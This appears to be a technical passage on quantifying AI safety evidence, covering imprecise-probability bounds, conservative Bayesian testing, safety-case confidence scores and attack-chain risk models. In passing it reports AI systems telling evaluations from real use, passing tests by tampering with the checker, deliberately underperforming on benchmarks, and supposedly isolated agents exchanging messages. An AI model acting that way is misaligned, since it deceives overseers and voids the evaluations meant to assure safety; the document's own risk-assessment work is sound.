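These bounds look tighter than the 95% limit of 0.0003 partly because they apply to an expected value. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) also gives formulas for the whole distribution. With s = 1, the highest 95% limit over all the priors equals the classical limit of 0.0003, and with s = 2 it is 0.00047. These are the figures to compare with a rule that requires 95% confidence that the failure rate is low enough.

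Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, argue that with s = 2 the estimated probability of an event falls too quickly when the event hasn't been observed. In their example, a system has four redundant components, and the analyst expects all four to fail in 0.5% of failure events. After 36 recorded events, none involving all four components, setting s = 2 cuts this figure to below 0.03%. Troffaes and colleagues suggest choosing s by asking how many observations without the event would persuade the analyst to halve its upper probability, and they find values from 1 to 10 reasonable. With s = 10, the AI developer would need about 100,000 passes before the upper expected value met the limit. Troffaes and colleagues worry less about zero counts when estimating a component's overall failure rate, which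 is closer to the AI example. Still, an assessor who uses s = 2 should be willing to say that two passed tests would halve the upper bound.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors often know something about a system before testing it, but not enough to specify a full prior. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation in 2011. The assessor states only the part of the prior she can defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with that part.

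Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to autonomous vehicles. Their assessor is confident to a degree θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p. If no test fails, the least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. Among the good values, ε is the one that a run of passes supports least. Among the bad values, those just above p are the hardest to rule out. Bayes' rule then gives

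confidence that the limit is met = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the developer of the AI system aimed for a failure rate of 0.00001, ten times better than the limit. The three methods then require very different numbers of tests:

| Method and requirement | Failure-free tests needed for a limit of 0.0001 |
| --- | --- |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, θ = 0.9, 95% confidence | 8,300 |
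| Imprecise beta model, s = 1, upper expected value | 10,000 |
| Imprecise beta model, s = 2, upper expected value | 20,000 |
| Classical 95% limit | 30,000 |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, θ = 0.5, 95% confidence | 32,700 |
| Imprecise beta model, s = 2, 95% confidence under every prior | 47,400 |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, θ = 0.1, 95% confidence | 57,100 |

The 10,000 tests are enough in the first row, but there the assessor was already 90% sure before testing, so the tests only had to raise this to 95%. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle causes no more fatalities per mile than human drivers, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality. Their method needs 69 million with θ = 0.9 and 476 million with θ = 0.1.

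The high prior confidence needs a justification. In a vehicle, it might come from a simple safety monitor that contains no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. High prior confidence is harder to justify for a large language model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have no complete blueprint of such a model's internal logic. An assessor who can defend only θ = 0.5 needs more tests than the classical method requires.

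Under this method, a single failure greatly increases the testing required. In the worst case, the good part of the prior now sits at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, because a failure counts most heavily against that value. If that rate is 0.000001 and θ is 0.9, one failure raises the required number of tests from 8,300 to about 54,000. If the assessor allows a rate of zero, no number of further passes can restore her confidence.

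The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is conservative for the confidence in a limit can be too optimistic for the expected failure rate, or for the chance of no failures in future use. Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the chance of no failures in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With a uniform prior, 4,602 passes give a 99% chance that the next 46 tasks will also pass. They then searched for the worst prior that gives the same probabilities as the uniform prior to three ranges of the failure rate, divided at 0.000001 and 0.0001. In the worst case, the same claim needs 46,861 passes, so most of the apparent strength of the evidence came from the uniform prior's shape inside those ranges.

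After a failure, developers may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that keeping the whole record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious. With the uniform prior, this raises the total number of tests required from 4,602 to 9,229. If the failure came on the 1,000th test, starting again would require a total of only 5,602.

### Testing one version and releasing another

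Developers often update AI systems, and after each update assessors must decide whether the old tests still count. Zhao and colleagues assign separate unknown failure rates to the old and new versions. The assessor has confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and they again look for the least favourable prior.

In the first row of the table, the old version passed 8,300 tests and θ was 0.9. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no tests of its own. If she is 99% sure, the formula requires about 2,400 new tests, and if she is 80% sure, about 22,000. The last figure is higher than the 8,300 tests that the old version needed because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but claims only that the new one is probably no worse. If she can directly justify the same 90% confidence in the new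 version, she should assess it from scratch.

More tests of the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. After a very long run of passes, the most likely explanation under the least favourable prior is that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is not.

### Use unlike the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose 99% of the tasks that customers give the system are like the tests, and the remaining 1% are unlike them, perhaps because they are in a language the developer never tested. Nobody knows the failure rate for those tasks, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall failure rate is then at most

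0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0103, or about 1.03%.

This is a Dempster-Shafer structure with a mass of 0.99 on the range from 0 to 0.0003 and a mass of 0.01 on the range from 0 to 1. The upper bound on its mean is 1.03%. A million more tests of the same kind would reduce the first range's contribution almost to zero, but the bound would stay above 1%, a hundred times the limit.

Testing the unusual tasks directly helps far more. With 60,000 passes and no failures on ordinary tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for those tasks is 0.00005. About 600 passes and no failures on tasks drawn from the unusual 1% would show, also at 95% confidence, that the system fails at most 0.5% of them, which adds another 0.00005. The total of 0.0001 meets the limit, although the two bounds hold together with only about 90% confidence. The developer must also know how common the unusual tasks are.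 If their share could be as high as 5%, 600 tests are not enough.

Engineers of automated vehicles divide a vehicle's use into situations for this reason. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method that combines Bayesian statistics with subjective logic, which is related to evidence theory, to estimate a separate failure probability for each situation. This works as long as engineers can list the situations. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts and conclude that established risk assessment has limited use for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended environments. Touzet and colleagues likewise doubt that observing a model's outputs in the laboratory can establish with certainty how it will behave elsewhere, or how models interact with users and each other.

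The gap is wider still if a model can tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test may behave the same way in it as in real use. But if an assessor can't rule out a difference, the share of use that is unlike the tests could be 100%, and the failure rate could be anywhere between 0 and 1 given the passes alone. If she could show that the system failed to recognise 1,000 of the 10,000 tests, those 1,000 would support an upper limit of 0.003 on the failure rate.

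Records of real use avoid part of this problem, but collecting them exposes people to the risk. One response is to release a system in stages, as Bishop and colleagues proposed for vehicles in 2022. Early use is limited to what the evidence already supports, and each failure-free period justifies a somewhat longer one. This is only suitable if an early failure would do limited harm.

### When the scoring decides the result

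To count failures, an assessor needs a rule for what qualifies as one, and the right rule is not obvious when a system can pass a test by cheating. Running more tests reduces the statistical error in the failure rate under any rule, but the assessor can't use those extra tests to determine which rule is right for a given decision.

The choice of scoring rule can change the verdict on compliance. Suppose reviewers find that in 20 of the 10,000 tests, the AI system passed only by tampering with the program that checked its work. If these count as passes, the failure rate is between 0 and 0.0003 and the verdict is undetermined. If they count as failures, the 95% limits are 0.0013 and 0.0029, and the system exceeds the safety limit. The assessor should choose the scoring rule before the tests, according to what the safety limit is meant to prevent, or report both verdicts.

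Sometimes the right score for a test depends on what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a vehicle's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on the simulator.

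Records can also be too coarse. A log may show that the monitor failed four times but not whether each failure was a missed danger or a false alarm. The 2026 paper shows that even when an assessor makes cautious assumptions about the missing detail, the resulting claims can be dangerously optimistic.

### Confidence scores for safety cases

Tests are usually only part of the evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with a main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it, and test results, analyses and assumptions at the bottom. Several researchers have used evidence theory to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves.

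*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) assigns each claim a mass g on "true" and the remaining 1 − g on "true or false". It puts no mass on "false", so every claim has a plausibility of 1 and no evidence can show that a system is unsafe. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet developed a fuller model. It separates doubt about a premise from doubt about whether the premise supports the conclusion, according to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). In the simplest case, if belief in the premise is 0.9 and belief in the step from premise to conclusion is 0.95, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 in the conclusion. The model also covers conclusions that need all of several premises, only one of them, or a mixture of the two.

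Herd and colleagues use subjective logic, which gives each claim a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty that add up to 1. In an illustrative safety case with inputs they chose, the main claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Its plausibility, which is belief plus uncertainty, is 0.95. If a regulator required 90% assurance, the verdict would be undetermined, because 0.90 lies between the belief and the plausibility.

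Dividing the number of passes by the total number of tests plus 2 gives a belief score. For 10,000 passes and no failures, the belief is 0.9998 and the remaining 0.0002 is uncertainty, which exactly matches the bounds from Walley's model with s = 2. But these scores apply to the statement that the next task will pass. An analyst who applied them to the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.0001 would report near certainty, although the classical confidence in that claim is only 63%.

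Dependent evidence can also produce a false finding of compliance. Suppose two teams analyse the same 10,000 passed tests, and the safety case includes both reports as independent evidence. Subjective logic then adds the counts as if there had been 20,000 passes, and the upper bound on the expected failure probability falls from 0.0002 to just below 0.0001. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is often not independent in practice, for instance when several measures rely on the same data set or AI model. They leave a systematic treatment of dependent evidence to future work.

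Graydon and Holloway examined a range of proposals for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and constructed counterexamples in which the calculations gave implausible results. A simple calculation shows one way this can happen. If a conclusion needs ten premises and each has a belief of 0.95, multiplying the beliefs gives 0.60. Merging the ten premises into two and giving each a belief of 0.95 raises the result to 0.90, even though the evidence is the same and the argument is less detailed.

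These scores can help reviewers find the weakest part of an argument by showing which input changes the result most. They are not a good basis for approving a system, because nobody has shown that arguments with a belief of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Practitioners have been slow to adopt them, and Herd and colleagues cite a study in which the main complaints were the extra effort and the lack of guidance.

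Evidence theory has had little visible influence on the assessment of the most advanced AI systems. Jackson and colleagues name five research traditions behind AI risk modelling, including engineering risk assessment and Bayesian networks but not evidence theory. This matters less for a measured failure rate, because an analyst can calculate the bound of 1.03% with ordinary arithmetic. The bound covers only the chance that the system fails, and several further events may have to happen before a failure causes serious harm.

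## Bounding a chain of events that ends in AI-enabled harm

An attacker who uses an AI system causes harm only if several steps succeed. To shut down a water utility, for example, a group would have to get the AI system to cooperate, build working malware, break into the utility's network, reach the controls and keep the operators from stepping in. Nobody can test this whole sequence, so analysts split it into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply the estimates. The estimates are uncertain, and if their errors are related, that can change whether the risk is judged to be within the safety limit.

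### From benchmark scores to expected damage

In their 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for modelling AI risk. One comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
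2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Split the probability further into the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate all of these for a world without AI, using incident records and expert review.
4. Choose benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks that measure what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
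6. Combine the estimates into an expected yearly damage, with its uncertainty.

For each estimate, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a confidence that the range contains the true value. An analyst could enter the range and the confidence directly as a Dempster-Shafer structure.

SaferAI instead fits smooth distributions to the answers. It uses beta distributions for probabilities and the PERT distribution for quantities such as the number of attackers. The mean of a PERT distribution is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. If an expert gives values of 10, 20 and 60 attackers, the assumed shape implies a mean of 25, a figure the expert never gave.

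A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value for each input, calculates the damage and repeats. All the draws represent lack of knowledge, so the result shows how uncertain the expected yearly damage is, not how much damage will occur in a given year. Suppose attackers succeed once every two years on average, at random times, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but about 61% of years have no damage. Murray and colleagues mention nested simulation as a possible extension that would separate chance from lack of knowledge.

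The method allows for some dependence. Experts estimate each attack step assuming the previous step succeeded. Each simulation run also takes all its inputs from one randomly chosen expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. However, the method treats the errors within one expert's answers as unrelated.

### What the cyber models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. They linked the estimates to two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage. An AI system that could reliably solve every benchmark task would raise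 it significantly further. The increase came from different factors in different scenarios, such as more attacks or more successful ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because the scenario required about 50 estimates from each of them, SaferAI also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply in the total, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high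 as the simulated experts'.

The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more closely than the humans did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because all five are the same model and can share its mistakes. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated estimates may systematically understate the total risk.

Even the human experts' ranges should be treated with caution. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. For each expert, Murray and colleagues measured how closely the width of the range tracked the distance from the group, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8. The low values suggest that some experts stayed confident even when their best guesses were far from the group's.

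The bounds on a chain of events can be wide. In a ransomware scenario without AI, SaferAI's analysts put the probability that the attackers run their own code on the victim's machines between 20% and 90%, with 50% most likely. They put gaining administrator rights between 25% and 90%, and collecting the files between 75% and 95%. Multiplying the low ends gives 4% and multiplying the high ends gives 77%, so the upper bound for these three steps alone is about 20 times the lower bound. The ends of each range are 5th and 95th percentiles, so the true value could lie outside it.

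SaferAI also tested whether expert review catches bad estimates. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities in this scenario, and the reviewer objected to all three. But SaferAI had warned him that some values might be false. And when it raised the probability of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, he said only that the estimates felt "a little high". This kind of review can catch gross errors in single steps, but a reviewer is much less likely to notice if every step is ten percentage points too low.

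### Bayesian networks and bands

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, is the other leading proposal. It recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Each node has a table of probabilities for its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. SaferAI also stores its models as Bayesian networks, but uses them mainly to multiply the estimates for the steps of a single attack. Jackson and colleagues build the network around a threshold, with a final node whose states might run from "low" to "intolerable".

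Their example is phishing, where nodes might represent how convincing the messages are, how much of the work AI automates and how well filters perform. They cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in phishing messages produced by a fully automated AI system. Messages from human experts did about as well, while 12% of recipients clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. An analyst could enter such a result at one node, and the network would update the probabilities at all related nodes.

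The white paper treats epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution at each node and merges the experts' opinions into one distribution before the calculation, so their disagreement appears only as extra spread. A missing arrow is an assumption of independence, which is easier to overlook than a dependence marked by an arrow. Adding arrows rapidly increases the number of distributions needed. A node influenced by four others with four states each needs 256, one for each combination of their states, and nobody has any data for most of those combinations.

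Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) avoid precise probabilities. In their method, as Murray and colleagues describe it, assessors place a scenario's likelihood in one of several bands spanning orders of magnitude, and combine that band with a severity level in a ten-level risk matrix. To estimate the likelihood, they suggest multiplying the probabilities that an AI system has a capability, that somebody misuses the capability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

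A band is an interval, so this is the closest of the three approaches to probability bounds. It doesn't assume that the events are independent, because each probability is conditional on the previous event. But the bands widen when the analyst multiplies them. If each of the three probabilities is known only to within a factor of ten, their product is known only to within a factor of a thousand. An analyst who then reports a single band discards most of that uncertainty, unless there is other evidence about the final result.

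### Five steps and a limit of 5%

Suppose experts estimate that each of the five steps in the water utility attack has a probability of success between 0.3 and 0.6, given that all earlier steps succeeded. Suppose also that the safety limit for an attempted attack is a 5% probability of success. These numbers are invented. Real limits of this kind are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues report that AI developers' thresholds for cyber risk generally lack explicit probabilities and often rely on words such as "meaningful" or "significant".

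Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.3⁵ = 0.24%, and multiplying the highest gives 0.6⁵ = 7.8%. The limit lies between them, so the risk could be above or below it.

The two barriers in the earlier example needed Fréchet bounds when nothing was known about how their failures were related. The five steps don't, because

P(all five succeed) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4).

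This equation holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. If skilled attackers tend to succeed at every step, the later probabilities are already higher, because they apply only to attackers who completed the earlier steps. If the experts had instead given the unconditional probability of each step, the Fréchet bounds would apply and the result could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

The wording of the questions therefore matters. Murray and colleagues ask for the probability of each step given only the previous one, and argue that this is equivalent for calculating the overall probability of success. That is correct if success at one step implies success at all earlier ones, but not necessarily otherwise. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and always succeed at steps 1 and 3, the rest always fail at both, and everyone has a 50% chance at step 2. The chance of completing all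 three steps is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. But success at step 2 doesn't depend on skill, so the probability of step 3 given step 2 is only 0.5, and the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, half the true value. An expert who pictures an attacker already deep inside a network will probably allow for all the earlier steps anyway, but the question should specify that they have all succeeded.

The conditions deal with dependence between the events. The experts' errors can still be related, and the intervals don't show how. Suppose an analyst gives each step a uniform distribution between 0.3 and 0.6, and the rule requires 95% confidence that the probability of success is at most 5%:

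| Errors in the five estimates | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding 5% | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1.8% | 3.4% | below 1% | pass |
| Fully shared | 2.6% | 6.9% | 17% | fail |
| Related in an unknown way | 1.7% to 2.6% | up to 7.3% | 0 to 33% | undetermined |

Every row uses the same ranges and distribution shapes, so the pass in the first row comes entirely from the assumption that the errors are independent.

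If all five probabilities are 0.45, the midpoint of the range, the result is 1.8%. If the experts underestimated every step by ten percentage points, so that each is really 0.55, the result is 5.0%. Independent errors rarely all fall in the same direction. Some estimates will be too low and others too high, so most of the error cancels. Fully shared errors never cancel, and they also raise the mean result, because the product gains more when all five values are high than it loses when all are low. Moving every step from 0.45 to 0.6 adds 5.9 percentage points, while moving every step down to 0.3 removes only 1.6.

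A rule that looked only at the mean would pass the system in all three rows, and so would hide the problem.

Between the extremes, the result depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. With a standard model of correlated errors (a Gaussian copula), the 95th percentile reaches the limit when the correlation between each pair of errors is about 0.4. A regulator who accepts the pass implicitly assumes that the correlation is lower than that.

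The way analysts merge expert opinions can have the same effect. Suppose half the experts put every step between 0.3 and 0.45, and the other half put every step between 0.45 and 0.6. If the analyst first merges the opinions on each step, each step gets a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.6, and the 95th percentile is again 3.4%. If each simulation run uses a single expert throughout, as SaferAI's does, the 95th percentile rises to about 5%, right at the limit. SaferAI's procedure is clearly better here, but it captures only the experts' disagreements and misses the mistakes they share.

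### How often analysts assume independence

In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that the assumption is "rarely justified". They don't count the models, so this is the judgment of people in the field rather than a survey result. SaferAI's models only partly fit this description, because they keep each expert's estimates together and let several steps depend on the same benchmark score.

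The main reason to doubt that the steps are independent is that AI capabilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. If experts misjudge how far a benchmark score carries over to real attacks, they will misjudge several steps in the same direction. The same happens if the score is too low because the testers didn't get the system's best performance or because the system deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect that such a shared error, if included in the models, would outweigh every other parameter.

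Modelling the dependence explicitly is difficult because each pair of parameters may need its own correlation, and five parameters have 10 pairs while ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that these correlations can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose. That is a good reason to keep models simple, but assuming independence is still not a safe default. For five steps, an analyst who can't estimate the correlations can still do two short calculations, one with independent errors and one with fully shared errors, and report both results. The table shows that fully shared errors are not quite the worst case, so the two results can reveal a problem with assuming independence but don't guarantee an upper bound on the risk.

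### What bounds would add

None of these three approaches uses p-boxes or evidence theory. Murray and colleagues considered imprecise probabilities, including Dempster-Shafer structures, and agreed that they represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly. They chose Bayesian networks partly because calculations with imprecise probabilities can be computationally demanding. That objection is fair for a large network used to answer many different questions, but it matters little for a single attack chain, where the risk rises as any input rises and two multiplications give the bounds.

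Bounds would show whether meeting a safety limit requires an assumption about dependence. If the limit for the water utility were 10%, the upper bound of 7.8% would meet it whether the errors were independent, shared or anything in between. If the limit were 5%, the analyst would have to defend an assumption about the errors or narrow the ranges.

Suppose better safeguards in the AI system reduce the first step's highest probability from 0.6 to 0.38. The upper bound falls to 0.38 × 0.6⁴ = 4.9%, and the attack chain meets the limit with no assumption about errors. The analyst must then check that the probability ranges for the later steps still apply. Attackers who get past the stronger safeguards may be more skilled than those who got past the old ones, which would make the remaining steps more likely to succeed.

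The upper bound is also only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate it. If an expert is 80% sure of each of the five ranges and the errors are independent, the probability that all five contain the true values is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the expert is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them, the probability is 80%. Shared errors therefore make the bounds more trustworthy here, although they made the system look worse in the table, so neither assumption is cautious for every question. The calculation covers only this route to the harm, and attackers may find others.

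### What bounds would lose

Bounds are often too wide to be useful when the analyst estimates total damage rather than a probability. Suppose 10 to 40 attackers each make 5 to 20 attempts a year, and a successful attack causes $100,000 to $1 million in damage. With a success probability between 0.24% and 7.8%, the expected damage is between about $12,000 and $62 million a year. The upper bound is about 5,000 times the lower one because the uncertainties in the four inputs multiply. Quantities are the weakest inputs because they have no natural maximum. In Murray and colleagues' study, the human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

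Wide bounds also make it hard to rank scenarios. If each step of a second attack has a probability between 0.35 and 0.65, its overall probability of success is between 0.5% and 11.6%. This range overlaps so much with the first attack's that the bounds can't show which attack deserves attention first. A simulation would rank them, although the order might depend on the assumed distributions.

Comparing protective measures within the same chain is easier. If one measure halves the probability of the first step and another cuts the probability of the fourth by a third, the first measure reduces the total risk more for every combination of values in the ranges, provided neither measure changes the other steps. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that two models may give very different figures for the yearly damage and still rank protective measures in the same order. That ranking may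 be enough for setting priorities, but enforcing a threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper bounds.

The third loss is the ability to update on new evidence, which may be the most serious loss for AI because the systems change so quickly. Suppose defenders record 20 attempts on water utilities and all of them fail. If the true probability of success were 7.8%, all 20 would still fail about one time in five, so the record doesn't rule out the upper bound and the range stays at 0.24% to 7.8%. A Bayesian analyst with uniform distributions and fully shared errors would lower the mean from 2.6% to 1.8%. That change reflects real information about which values are more likely, which plain intervals can't represent, although a suitable set of priors could.

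Analysts can use the two methods together. They can update a network with new evidence and use it to rank protective measures from month to month. When somebody proposes to release an AI system because the modelled risk is below a limit, analysts can recalculate the same chain with bounds to show the regulator whether the case for release depends on an unproven assumption that errors are independent.

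## Errors in the risk model itself

The bounds for the attack on the water utility, 0.24% to 7.8%, cover only attackers who go through the five steps. Suppose an attacker can skip all five by bribing an employee, and bribery works one time in ten. The true chance of success is then 10%, above the upper bound, even though the experts' range for every step was correct.

The guarantee that makes bounds rigorous covers the arithmetic, not the choice of formula. Widening the inputs doesn't remove model-form uncertainty, which is doubt about the structure of the risk model, including events it leaves out. An analyst could set all five steps to their worst values and still miss the bribe. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation exchanged messages in July 2026. A risk model that assumed they were isolated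 would have had the wrong structure.

Engineers have several remedies, and each needs information from outside the model.

### Calculating with rival models

An analyst who can't tell which of several models is right can calculate bounds with each and take the envelope. For the two barriers, one model assumes independent failures and the other a shared power supply, and their envelope runs from 0.0001 to about 0.0025. It contains the true value if either model is right. If a flood can disable both barriers, both models are wrong, and the envelope may be too narrow.

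The list of models can be long. Ye, Pohlmann and colleagues, in *A Model-Averaging Method for Assessing Groundwater Conceptual Model Uncertainty*, studied part of the Death Valley region, where hydrologists had five estimates of how much water seeps into the ground and five interpretations of the geology. Together with other assumptions, these gave 25 models of the groundwater flow, all plausible given the data.

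Ye and colleagues averaged their models instead of taking the envelope. Averaging gives a more precise answer, but it treats doubt about which model is right as if it were variation, as mixing conflicting expert opinions does. If one model puts the probability of harm at 0.0004 and another at 0.0014, their average of 0.0009 meets a limit of 0.001, but the system exceeds the limit if the second model is right.

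Jackson and colleagues also favour averaging models for AI risk, citing weather forecasters, who weight each model by how well it has predicted past weather. They add that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. Weighting and comparing models are both sound ideas, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the weights. Agreement between models also means little if their builders read the same papers and left out the same event.

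### Comparing predictions with observations

A model's predictions can also be checked against what happens. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, define validation as a quantitative assessment of a model against experimental observations. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008), in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, measure the mismatch by an area. If F is the predicted cumulative distribution and S is the share of observations at or below each value, then

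mismatch = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx.

The result has the same unit as the quantity. If a model predicts that a repair takes exactly 2 hours and the only observed repair took 5, the mismatch is 3 hours. For p-boxes, the metric includes only the area where the predicted bounds and the observed bounds don't overlap. A prediction of 1 to 3 hours and an observation of 5 to 6 hours have a mismatch of 2 hours.

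Analysts can then widen the predicted p-box to allow for the mismatch, as the analysts in Sandia's tank challenge did with a modified version of the metric. Analysts can also pool observations that test different predictions by replacing each observation with its cumulative probability under the model. If the model is right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A low mismatch can be misleading. A model that predicts only that a probability lies between 0 and 1 can never have a mismatch. Ferson and colleagues accept this because the prediction is true, and they treat its lack of precision as a separate fault. They also see it as an advantage that small errors in the tails hardly affect the mismatch, but this is a drawback for a safety limit. If one repair in 1,000 takes 20 hours longer than the model predicts, the mismatch is only 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

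The metric also requires observations of the outcome, and serious harm is rare. When the outcome is either harm or no harm, the mismatch is the gap between the predicted probability and the observed share. Suppose the two-barrier model leaves out a leak that causes harm on 0.5% of demands, more than twice the model's upper bound of 0.002. The next 100 demands still have a 61% chance of passing without harm. If they do, the mismatch will be 0.0001, which would not reveal the leak.

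For the worst AI risks, there are no outcomes to check a model against. Jackson and colleagues point out that no one can validate a model of these risks without outcomes, and that the model's purpose is to prevent those outcomes. They suggest validating parts of the model, for example with trials that measure how much better novice hackers perform with an AI system. Such a trial can correct the estimate for one step of an attack, but it can't show that the list of attacks is complete.

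### Reserving mass for what nobody has listed

In evidence theory, an analyst can allow for possibilities missing from a list either by putting mass on the empty set, which Smets's model permits, or by adding a category called "other".

This difference affects the probabilities used to make a decision. In the earlier shutdown example, the engineer's masses gave the pump a pignistic probability of 0.7. Suppose she now thinks there is a 10% chance that the cause is not on her list of pump, valve and sensor. If she puts a mass of 0.1 on the empty set and scales the other masses down to 0.9, the pignistic formula divides by 0.9, which cancels out her doubt and gives the pump 0.7 again. If she puts the 0.1 on an explicit "other" category instead, the pump gets 0.63 and the unlisted cause keeps 0.1, so the explicit category is the safer choice.

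In a risk calculation, "other" stands for events whose probability of causing harm is unknown. If it has a mass of c, and the model's upper bound is U, then

overall upper bound = (1 − c) × U + c.

For the two barriers, U is 0.002, and with c = 0.001 the overall upper bound is about 0.003. This bound can't be lower than c, so if the analyst reserves more than 0.001 for "other" and knows nothing about its consequences, no system can be shown to meet a limit of 0.001, however good its barriers are.

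The value of c therefore has to come from a source other than tests of the barriers. A developer can at least estimate how often customers give its AI system tasks unlike those in its tests, but it can't count events that nobody has thought of.

### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

One possible source for the number is the record of past mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, the full probability is

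P(X) = P(X given sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given flawed argument) × P(flawed).

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose that the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

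Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculations, because each can fail separately:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from the rate at which it loses heat. Radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth, was unknown at the time.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left one reaction, involving lithium-7, out of their model.
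- **Calculations.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. These rates are only a loose guide to flaws in safety reports, but they make a flaw rate of one in a billion hard to believe.

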